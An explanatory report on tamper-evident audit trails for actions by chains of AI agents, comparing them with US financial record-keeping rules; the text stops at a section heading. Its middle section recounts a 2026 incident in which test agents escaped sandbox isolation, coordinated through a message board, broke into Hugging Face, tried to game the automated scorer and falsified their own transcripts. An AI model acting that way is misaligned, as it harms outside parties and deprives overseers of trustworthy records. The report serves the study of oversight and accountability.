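# Tamper-evident audit trails for actions taken by chains of AI agents

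## What a record of delegated AI actions has to show

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents, and when a job goes wrong, the people who bear the loss need to find out who did what. Computer security has long used audit trails for this purpose. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an audit trail as a chronological record of system activities that is sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events around an operation from start to result. Banks, hospitals and drug manufacturers have kept such records for decades. Chains of agents make reconstructing events harder, because a single operation can pass through several firms' systems before it has any effect a person would notice.

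### A lost payment

In a hypothetical case, a finance manager tells her company's paying agent to pay a supplier's €4,800 invoice. The paying agent has no confirmed bank account for the supplier, so it sends a request to a checking agent that another firm runs as a service. The checking agent starts a subagent (an agent to which another agent delegates part of its task) to look up the account. The subagent returns the wrong account number, the checking agent passes it back, and the paying agent sends the money, which the company never recovers.

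The manager is the originating principal, the person or organisation whose instruction began the work. The delegation chain runs from her through the paying agent and the checking agent to the subagent. Two organisations operate agents along the way, and each operator normally holds the records of its own agents only. Somebody investigating the loss would want four records:

1. The manager's instruction to the paying agent: who gave it, when, for which invoice and up to what amount.
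2. The paying agent's request to the checking agent, the person on whose behalf it made the request, and the answer it received.
3. The checking agent's hand-over to the subagent, the sources the subagent consulted, and the account number it returned.
4. The payment: the amount, the receiving account, the agent that sent the money and the instruction behind it.

The company's recorder, the software that writes the audit trail, can produce records 1, 2 and 4. Record 3, which explains the loss, originates inside the checking firm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among agents, the duty of keeping trails coherent across agents and organisations. In the invoice example, that operator is presumably the company, which cannot make the checking firm's software record anything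 unless a contract provides for it.

### How each property can fail alone

Completeness means that every action in scope has a record. Attribution means that each record identifies the agent that acted and the originating principal. Integrity means that nobody has changed, reordered or removed a record since the recorder wrote it.

Suppose the checking firm's software logs requests and replies but writes nothing when an agent starts a subagent. Records 1, 2 and 4 exist, they name the right parties, and nobody has altered them. Attribution and integrity hold, but completeness does not. Investigators can see that a wrong number came out of the checking firm, but they can't tell where it came from or even that a subagent existed. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) treats this as an unsolved measurement problem, because a missing entry looks the same whether the step never happened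 or the software failed to record it.

Such gaps occur without bad intent. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified release of SWE-agent, a widely used program for driving coding agents. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the program rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections of this kind, or over an argument the program did not accept, left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs in one set. Those records all looked orderly, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they kept a second record outside the program.

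Nian and colleagues limit the actions "in scope" to those that bear on policy: tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and hand-overs to other agents. The record need not include every computation inside the model. An entry can still be useless if it lacks detail, as in their example of a database call logged without the query or the data returned. If record 3 read only "account look-up performed", it would have the same problem, and it makes most sense to treat that as a gap in completeness. Missing details can also make it impossible to check whether an agent followed a rule. If the company requires a person to approve any payment to a new account, and record 4 has no field for approvals, the other entries cannot show whether the agent complied.

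Even if all four records exist and are unaltered, Record 4 will show the manager making the payment if the paying agent used her login at the bank. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that an agent's calls are often indistinguishable in the logs from the user's own. Attribution can also fail if Record 3 names the subagent and the checking agent but omits the manager. The checking firm would then know that a look-up went wrong but couldn't connect it to anyone's payment.

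Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call this second failure the attribution gap in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They consider it more dangerous than a call with no credentials, because every formal check passes. They cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their systems, with the caveat "if representative", which seems right for an industry survey. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, offers one remedy. Every entry carries the whole call chain from the originating principal downwards, and separately names the agent that chose the action and the agent that executed it. Record 3 would then list the manager, the paying agent, the checking agent and the subagent, in that order.

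For integrity, let all four records exist with the full chain in each. A week after the loss an employee of the checking firm opens record 3 and replaces the wrong account number with the right one. Every action still has its record and every record still names the right parties, but the file now points to the company as the source of the error. (Had the employee deleted record 3, completeness would have gone too.)

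An intact log can also be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm whose agent log carries valid signatures, passes every check, and lists three outgoing emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway lists four. The checks authenticate the entries the firm handed over, but they cannot detect that an entry was never written. The gateway's list does not prove that the agent sent the fourth email, since a person using the same account could have sent it.

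### Detecting a change

Two cryptographic tools provide most of the integrity protection. The first is a hash, a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from data of any size, from a single payment record to a whole archive. According to NIST's glossary, changing a single bit of the data yields "a completely different" value. If the company receives a hash of record 3 on the day of the payment and keeps it, anyone who recomputes the hash and compares the two values will detect the employee's edit. This works only if the employee can't alter the old hash. Computing a hash takes no secret, so an employee who controls both the record and its stored hash can replace them together.

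A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, it gives assurance of where the data came from, that nobody has altered it, and of non-repudiation, meaning the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. It does not keep the contents confidential. If the checking firm signs its answer to the paying agent, the firm cannot later credibly claim to have sent a different account number.

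Neither tool shows whether a record was true when the recorder wrote it. Dai and colleagues tested this by giving a coding agent's software a hash chain over its own log, in which each entry carries a hash of the one before, and then making the software falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had not produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. Financial auditors check separately that the events on the books happened, which they call occurrence. Without that check, a log of invented events could pass as complete and intact.

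Hashes and signatures make a log tamper-evident, so a checker can detect alterations, but not tamper-proof, which would make alterations impossible. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, regard prevention as impractical when others do not trust the party keeping the records, and aim for detection instead. Tampering goes undetected if no one examines the log, and their scheme assumes at least one auditor whom nobody can corrupt. The term "tamper-proof" is still in use. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper, ask how agents can log their actions "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Zhao lists "tamper-proof" among the claims that no evidence can establish.

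An audit trail also differs from the transcript that most agent software already saves, because an audit trail needs a checker. A transcript holds the inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results of one agent's run. Developers use transcripts to find faults, and they work well for this. Dai and colleagues gave three language models the records of 140 coding runs, and the models named the underlying fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of them, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code.

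A developer usually trusts the software that wrote the transcript and wants to fix it. An insurer or a court did not see the run, and may have received the transcript from a firm with money at stake. The same study is discouraging for these readers. The researchers carefully altered one thing in copies of 115 records. Two of the models flagged 49% of the altered copies. The third flagged 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the untouched originals. Dai and colleagues then examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had a log that the framework writes about itself. Language models from two vendors made those judgements by reading the source code. Human annotators spot-checked other parts of the audit, but not this one. A transcript also covers only one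 run, and the invoice passed through three agents at two firms.

### Who might change the record

An agent, an intruder and the operator could each have reason to alter the invoice records, and they have different powers to do so. If the subagent's process can write to the folder that holds its own log, it can overwrite record 3, by mistake or because a cleaner log helps with its task. An intruder who has stolen the paying agent's credentials and redirected the payment would want to delete record 4. Surapani and colleagues cite the risk that an attacker will erase evidence of a break-in as a reason for tamper-resistant logs. The operator is the checking firm, which faces a claim for €4,800, and perhaps many like it, and owns the machines that store record 3.

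| Safeguard | Against the agent | Against an intruder with the agent's credentials | Against the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can add entries to the log but cannot edit old ones | Works | Works, unless the intruder also gains administrator rights | Fails: the operator sets the permissions |
| The agent signs each record with its own key | Fails: the agent can sign a false replacement | Fails if the credentials include the key | Fails if the operator controls the key, as it usually does |
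| The operator keeps hashes of the records in a separate system | Works | Works, unless the intruder reaches that system | Fails: the operator can replace record and hash together |
| An outside party keeps the hashes | Works | Works | Works, unless the outside party colludes |

Even the protection in the last row covers only entries the recorder has already written. Any of the three can still cause the recorder to write a false entry or none at all.

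*BioFirewall* (2026) describes an example of the case in the third row, a system that screens AI agents' genome designs for biosecurity risks. The paper acknowledges that the hash chain in the system's log detects only accidental damage and tampering by people without special privileges. One administrator controls both the log and the checker, and could cut the log short, or rewrite it from any point and recompute the hashes. Detecting that would require a second party to hold the latest hash. The software has a hook for this, but the designers run no such service.

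The column that matters depends on who is asking. If the checking firm wants to know what its own subagent did, protection against the agent and the intruder is enough. The company on the other side of the dispute needs protection against the checking firm. Zhao therefore treats an agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party, which is the sensible assumption for any outsider.

### What a true record leaves open

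If all four records are present, correctly attributed, unaltered and true, the investigators learn that the subagent took the account number from, say, an old web page, and that the paying agent sent €4,800 to it eleven seconds later. They still have to judge whether it was wise to pay a new account based on one check by an outside agent. That depends on how much time or money a phone call to the supplier would have taken and how often such checks go wrong, and neither fact is in the log.

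Intent is harder still to show. Booth and colleagues want agents to log intent along with actions, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to capture reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected. Those traces are worth having, but they are the agent's own account of itself. A subagent that made an honest mistake and one that followed an instruction hidden in the web page might both write "found on the supplier's site". Signing that sentence does not distinguish the two cases. As *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) acknowledges, a signature is evidence of which bytes an agent released and by what path, but it cannot establish that the output was benign.

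The manager's intentions are no easier to recover. Surapani and colleagues say that signatures reliably prove that the holder of a key approved something, but that proving a person understood and intended the particular result is an open problem that more cryptography will not solve. A signature on record 1 proves that the manager's key authorised payment of the invoice, but she never saw the account number. According to Zhao, even a full set of records cannot establish legal responsibility, so who bears the €4,800 depends on the contract between the two firms or, failing that, on a court.

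## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the state of its records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident left millions of records, compared with the four needed in the invoice example. Published accounts still differ on what the agents were seeking and whether their logs were reliable.

### What happened

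The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and return a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI ran it with its usual cyber safeguards off, to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the intrusion ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another or the open internet.

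Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from those 198. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They found they could leave notes for each other in an internal store of software packages, and the notes grew into a message board. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which escalated on 11 July. By the end, they had run code on 41 of the workers (server processes) behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories.

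Nobody at OpenAI had ordered any of this, but some of its staff had seen it begin. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and blocked the routes the agents had used, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that point how significant the agents' communication was. The June alert had worked and people had interpreted it correctly, but their findings did not reach anyone who would have acted on them.

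### What the outside investigators had

OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine its records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report their findings from three visits to OpenAI's premises, totalling six days, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their text, and they state that it removed nothing important apart from the redactions marked there.

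The researchers worked from two bodies of data, one of which was a copy of the message board. The part of the package store that held the board contained about 20 million entries, and OpenAI gave the researchers the 1.2 million that began with "zz", a prefix the agents put on their messages. Most of these were fragments of some 6,000 files that agents had cut up to share, and about 63,000 were ordinary messages. The team also examined the remaining 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication.

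The other body of data was about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The researchers asked how OpenAI had built this set and noted its limits. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts containing the board's address. The two sets overlap, but on these rounded figures, about a hundred transcripts in the first set were not in the second.

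The selection method matters because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. A search for the board's address finds the agents that used the board. It would miss an agent that attacked something alone or communicated by another route, unless the earlier search for signs of intrusion caught it. The researchers could ask OpenAI for more data, and received it several times, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model to see how it behaved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

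Within those limits, the researchers measured how complete their records were by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because most transcripts had gaps, the actions the researchers could see came to a bit over 90%. Some gaps arose when the containers the agents ran in reset, which erased recent history. Other transcripts stopped early, and the researchers do not know how many.

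The test works well for messages, but it cannot measure how many of the agents' other actions are missing, because a command that an agent ran but never mentioned on the board has no counterpart to check against. It also covers only one board. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the package store, a figure the researchers find plausible but did not investigate closely. They also found agents exchanging files through outside services, which they judge to be a small share.

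A second weakness is that agents could have rewritten their messages on the board for several days before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Agents had gained administrator access to the package store around 13 July, and by 19 July they controlled the cluster of machines it ran on. Wijk and colleagues think material changes are unlikely, because they saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed, and because agents had little reason to do so. But they had no transcripts from the days after 13 July, and they do not rule out such changes. A hash of the board taken on 13 July and stored elsewhere would have made it possible to check.

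The transcripts also lacked the chronology that NIST's definition of an audit trail assumes. They recorded roughly when each run began and ended, but not when the agent took each action. OpenAI told the researchers that it could not recover the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. On their second visit, the researchers devised a way to estimate them and checked the estimates against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved. They call the method reasonably well validated but warn that every time in their graphs may be slightly off.

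Twenty checks are enough to catch a method that usually fails, but they are weak evidence against occasional large errors. If the method badly misplaced one action in ten, a random sample of 20 would include none of these errors about 12% of the time. Such errors hardly matter for the broad sequence of events, but they would matter in a dispute about which of two agents found a password first, or whether an agent had read a warning before it acted.

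Other AI agents did most of the reading, because three people could not read a thousand very long transcripts in six days (the agents' reading alone used about $400,000 in free credits). These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. One of them left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described how an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change at Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The write-up never made clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the attacker had the approval of the other agents on the board. The researchers found no case of an analysis agent lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed one.

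### The record on Hugging Face's side

Hugging Face investigated separately and, for the first days, did not know whose agents were involved. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI-assisted detection system raised the first alarm, and the company brought in outside forensic specialists and notified law enforcement. Its later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. Hugging Face rebuilt these actions from logs on a code sandbox that the attackers had used. The figure includes only the actions it could recover, and the company had no way of knowing the total.

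In the quoted passages, Hugging Face refers to "the agent" in the singular, but METR and Redwood counted about 700 agents. To Hugging Face, the actions looked like the work of one intruder, and the division of labour among the agents was visible only in OpenAI's records.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by matching small details, as neither company's records alone identified the attacker. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in, and that its investigation had also turned up the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account. On that evidence, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, nine days after the attack escalated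 and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

Accounts of the motive also differ. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI similarly describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. Wijk and colleagues, who had read the agents' reasoning or had analysis agents read it for them, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents were already convinced that their task had no solution, and so no answer to steal. This argument is persuasive and rests on evidence Hugging Face did not have. It isn't decisive, because the reasoning is the agents' own account of themselves and the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of whatever transcript they were reading.

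### Altered transcripts

The scorer is also why the agents took an interest in their own records. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would search each transcript for signs that the agent had obtained its flag the wrong way. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not switched on.

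An automated classifier found that at least 20% of the agents in METR and Redwood's set expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. The researchers think it read the criteria narrowly. Earlier estimates with looser criteria, which also counted other ways of interfering with the scorer, were around 50%. Some agents went further and falsified what their transcripts displayed. The researchers found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, a little over 7% of the set. All the cases they saw were small tests and easy to spot. In one, the transcript showed a harmless command returning a word that the command could not have produced.

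The count of 96 is a minimum, because the classifier missed several cases that the researchers found by other means, including one by the agent that had founded the board. More skilful falsification would also be harder to find. The researchers reply that the gap between these crude tests and a change that leaves no trace is wide, and that they would expect to have seen something in between. This is reasonable, but it assumes that agents improve at tampering in steps and that the steps would show up in the transcripts the researchers had.

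Whenever agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to deceive the automated scorer. The researchers found no agent whose stated aim was to mislead people, and OpenAI reports little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The agents also seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, although anyone with the full transcript could read it. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Whether an agent meant to deceive a scorer or a person matters a good deal for judging the models, but less for someone relying on the transcript, because a false entry written for a scorer misleads a human reader just as well.

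OpenAI's account of the same behaviour is hard to reconcile with this. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues write that agents used their technique "to alter outputs in our actual transcripts", which came from OpenAI.

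Both statements could be true if they refer to different things. The graders and monitors may read some other copy, although Wijk and colleagues guess that a scorer, had OpenAI used one, would have read transcripts like theirs. OpenAI may also have been thinking mainly of erasure, and the two documents agree on that point, because the researchers saw no agent succeed in removing an earlier entry by 13 July. Or OpenAI's statement may be true only because no grader was reading transcripts in this test. The outside researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so neither document addresses the other.

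Until OpenAI specifies which logs it means, the METR and Redwood finding deserves more weight than OpenAI's account. The finding includes a count and an example, and the researchers had little to gain from it, since they acknowledge that they depend on good relations with AI companies and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions. OpenAI's more reassuring account has nonetheless spread more widely. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, an agency story from October, reports that OpenAI acknowledged that its models tried "unsuccessfully" to erase or modify their logs.

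Hashing every transcript as it grew would have helped with the other open question, whether any agent later altered its log. It would not have exposed the falsified entries, because they were already false when the recorder wrote them, as in Dai and colleagues' test. Preventing such entries requires a recorder that the agent cannot reach.

### Who gave the orders

Attribution was the weakest of the three properties. The agents on the board chose their own names, often based on the task they were working on. The founder called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task arrived and took a name that also began with PHASEONE (the researchers call it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted the rest). The researchers thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of some large project until their third visit, when they learned it was part of an agent's name.

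Identifying the run that had written a message required tracing the message back to the transcript containing the action. The package store's access records would probably have been little help for the activity in May and June, because many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single credential for the store until early July.

PHASEONE[big] became the main coordinator of the effort to fool the scorer. It received a dossier of research from the founder, decided which approaches to pursue, and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. By the researchers' estimate, it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and more than 15% of its own assignments concerned manipulating transcripts. It also turned some long-running agents into recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments likely to ruin their own tasks.

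Agents that accepted work from PHASEONE[big], a coordinator that no person had appointed, often passed parts of it on. The researchers took 30 runs at random and found that 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to this agent, directly or through others. With a sample of 30, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, and even the lower figure is substantial.

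The idea of an originating principal fits these runs awkwardly. OpenAI started every run and gave each agent a single task, with instructions to use only the specified flaw. A record built on the SARC design, with the whole call chain in every entry, would presumably name OpenAI's evaluation as the principal behind each action. That would be formally correct and would help Hugging Face know whom to hold responsible, but it would omit the instruction the agent was actually following. OpenAI has a collaboration tool that lets its models start subagents and exchange messages through a channel the company controls, but these hand-overs went through a package store that nobody had designed to carry them. The researchers add that agents may have taken requests on the board for legitimate instructions, since OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings.

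The agents ran into the attribution problem themselves, because the board had no authentication. An agent put a name at the start of its message, and any other agent could use the same name. On the morning of 13 July, amid doubts about whether certain messages were genuine, an agent calling itself CDA23 posted a public key and a digital signature. It then signed the messages with the largest consequences, those telling others to go ahead, wait or stop. Within about an hour, another agent reported that it had verified the signature. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys of their own, and 429 messages on the board carried signatures, under 1% of the total.

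The agents accepted each signing key the first time it appeared, without verifying who had posted it. A valid signature therefore showed that a message came from whoever had posted the key, but not which run that was. An impostor who posted a key first would have passed every later check, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Still, the signatures addressed a real weakness, and they covered instructions, which are the hardest thing to reconstruct afterwards.

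### Erased traces without the reasoning

A second investigation, published on 1 October 2026, shows how much the METR and Redwood team benefited from having the agents' reasoning. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, report that Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, spent 48 hours using only public data to trace OpenAI agents. The agents had been active between March and September on the websites of the Australian government and other bodies. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, counts 55 sites and notes that most of the data the agents collected was public.

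The agents seem to have started with ordinary research questions, such as ones about Australian prescription statistics. When their own tools could not fetch a page, they had public web services fetch it. One of these services publishes a report on every link it opens, and those reports gave the investigators much of their evidence. The agents also opened private accounts on it, which hid their searches from outsiders, and set up temporary mailboxes, one of which deleted itself after 48 hours. Majid and colleagues found attempts to reach exposed configuration files and to get extra records out of a US Department of Education database, but no proof that any succeeded. Because some records were gone or out of reach, they could not rule out access to sensitive data.

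The firm also could not establish whether the agents meant to hide their activity or were responding to the constraints of a test. Pippa Thompson, a co-founder, told the Financial Times it was possible that they were "deliberately using these tools to cover their tracks", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*. An innocent explanation is that websites often require an account, an account often requires an email address, and a disposable mailbox is the quickest way for a program to get one. The traces would be the same in either case. The headlines in The Straits Times and Yeni Şafak would lead readers to think a cover-up was established, though both articles report that the firm could not tell.

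Agents are not always responsible for missing records. Majid and colleagues reproduce a request for prescription data that an agent posted on a public wiki on 21 June. A wiki administrator later deleted the request, which survives because someone else had kept a copy.

OpenAI responded that most of the activity involved routine research tasks. That may well be right, and OpenAI is best placed to know. According to Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, which also draws on the Financial Times, Majid pointed out that OpenAI has primary access to its agents' reasoning logs, while the affected organisations hold some records. An Australian official who wants to know why an agent opened a self-deleting mailbox would have to ask the company that ran it.

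## Financial records: retention rules and the US order-tracking system

An investigator who relies on a company's own records depends on the company having made them, kept them and not altered them. US financial regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. They have used prison sentences for people who destroy records and rules on how firms store them. For trading in shares and options, they have also built a central database that no single broker controls.

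### Shredding at Arthur Andersen

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in late 2001. That October, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, the US markets regulator) was making inquiries, Andersen's staff began destroying Enron papers in bulk. They stopped the day after the SEC's subpoena arrived. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 of corruptly persuading its employees to destroy evidence. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong.

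At the time, according to Justice Department guidance, the offence of persuading others to destroy papers did not cover the "individual shredder", who destroyed them without involving anyone else. A separate obstruction offence applied only once a proceeding was pending, and no law required auditors to keep their working papers for a fixed period.

Congress closed these gaps in July 2002 with section 802 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The section made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to knowingly alter, destroy, conceal or falsify a record, or make a false entry in one, in order to obstruct a federal investigation (U.S. Code, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, 2011). The offence also covers acts in "contemplation of" an investigation that has not begun. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones, according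 to the law firm McLane's *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act*.

A companion provision requires auditors of listed companies to keep their working papers for five years, with up to ten years in prison for a knowing and wilful breach. An SEC rule of 2003 lengthened the period to seven years and requires auditors to keep documents on significant matters that are inconsistent with their final conclusions. This is sensible, because an auditor free to choose would naturally keep the papers that support the opinion. The plans an AI agent considered and rejected are worth keeping for the same reason.

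The 20-year offence protects the integrity of existing records and requires intent, so a clerk who loses a file by accident does not commit it, and neither does a firm that never wrote the file.

### Storage that nobody can rewrite

Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep their main trading ledgers for six years and their business communications for three. For many years, broker-dealers that kept these records electronically had to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). Corrections in WORM storage are added as new records, and the originals remain.

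The SEC (2022) amended the rule to add a second option, which the law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) calls the audit-trail alternative. A broker may now keep records in a system that allows changes, provided the system also keeps a time-stamped history of every modification and deletion. The history must identify the person, if any, who made each change and hold enough information to re-create the original. Firms may still use WORM storage, according to the SEC guide to the amendments. The change addressed a complaint that many brokers, whose working systems have to allow edits, were paying for a second, unchangeable copy only to satisfy the rule.

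In the invoice example, WORM storage would have kept the wrong account number that the checking firm's employee later replaced. The audit-trail alternative would have recorded the edit, the employee's name and the time, as long as the employee couldn't reach the software that writes the history. The two options protect about equally well against a dishonest employee, but the alternative is weaker against a dishonest firm, because the firm's own administrators run that software.

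The rule also covers brokers that have the records but refuse to hand them over. FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022) explains that, before the amendments, a broker with only electronic records had to file an undertaking from an independent third party, which promised to furnish the records to regulators on request and to give them access if the broker failed to. (FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the body through which US brokers regulate themselves.) A broker can now file an undertaking from one of its own senior executives instead. The executive must be able to get the records directly or through a specialist who reports to them, so a trading desk cannot withhold the records.

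The executive works inside the firm but outside the trading desk. That is enough separation for a regulator worried about one rogue trader, and it makes a named person accountable. The old arrangement, which relied on a third party, was better for a regulator worried about the firm itself, although the third party could only access the broker's record store and kept no copy of its own.

### One order through several brokers

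Under both regimes, each firm keeps its own records, but a single share order can pass through several firms in less than a second. Until recently, regulators reconstructed such orders mainly from "blue sheets", named after the coloured paper on which the SEC once sent questionnaires to brokers. The electronic version covers only executed trades, not changed or cancelled orders, so it is of little use against spoofing, in which someone tries to move the price by placing orders they mean to cancel.

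In May 2010 US share indices lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes and then largely recovered. After this "flash crash" the SEC ordered a better market surveillance system, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Rule 613, adopted in the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), required the stock exchanges and FINRA to build one database to record customers and order events across the whole market. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and in July 2024 the exchanges and FINRA reported that the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) was fully in place.

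In a hypothetical case, a retired teacher tells a small broker, Alder, to buy 500 shares at no more than $20 each. Alder does not trade on any exchange itself, so it passes the order to a larger broker, Birch. Birch's software sends 300 shares' worth to an exchange and 200 to a third broker, Cedar, which sells from its own holdings. Each firm numbers orders in its own way, and each reports its own part:

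| Event | Who reports it | Identifiers in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Alder receives the order | Alder | Alder's order number A1, and a code for the teacher's account |
| Alder sends the order to Birch | Alder | A1, route number R1, and codes for both firms |
| Birch accepts it | Birch | R1, Birch's order number B1, and codes for both firms |
| Birch splits the order and sends it on | Birch | B1, route number R2 (to the exchange) and R3 (to Cedar) |
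| The exchange and Cedar accept their parts | The exchange and Cedar | R2 with the exchange's number X1; R3 with Cedar's number C1 |
| The shares change hands | The exchange and Cedar | X1 and C1, with price, quantity and time |

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a request for public comment on the system's future, describes how the database links these reports by a "daisy chain approach". Alder's report of sending and Birch's report of accepting both contain R1, so the database links them. Birch's reports tie R1 to B1, and B1 to R2 and R3, and so on down to the trades. The database then gives every event in the chain the same identifier, the CAT-Order-ID. A regulator can trace Cedar's sale back to the account at Alder.

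Cedar knows only that R3 came from Birch, not who the teacher is or even that Alder exists. In the SARC design for agents, each entry carries its whole call chain, so it can be understood on its own but shows each later agent everyone who came before it. The daisy chain hides each firm's customers from the next firm, but tracing an order requires every link. If Birch garbles R1, the records below it can no longer be traced to the teacher.

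Firms report by 8 a.m. the day after the trade, and the database operator tells them about errors by noon. Corrections are due by 8 a.m. on the third day after the trade. Regulators can see the raw reports from the second day after the trade and get the corrected and linked data by 8 a.m. on the sixth.

Both the sender and the receiver report most hand-overs, so the operator can detect when one report is missing. If Alder reports sending R1 and nobody reports accepting it, the operator knows which two firms to ask. Two-sided reporting therefore solves a good part of the missing-entry problem that Nian and colleagues describe in agents' logs, though it cannot catch an order that both sides leave out.

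It is also expensive, and trading firms want less of it. A trade group for firms that trade on their own account urged the SEC to drop "duplicative reporting" of orders and cancellations sent to exchanges. Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms, asked the SEC to rely on the exchanges' data where possible. The SEC asked for public comment, including on whether accuracy would suffer. The firms' argument is fairly good for orders sent to an exchange, since the exchange has its own record and little reason to hide it. It is weaker for orders sent from one broker to another, because the second broker's report is the only check on the first's.

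The chain also lacks some links by design. An investment manager may buy 50,000 shares in one order for forty clients and divide them up afterwards. The broker's report of that division lists the accounts and quantities, but under the broker rules filed with the SEC it need not be linked to any particular order or trade. The database then shows which clients received shares and which orders bought them, but not which order supplied which client. An agent that combines invoices from several managers into one payment would create the same gap.

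### Whose clock

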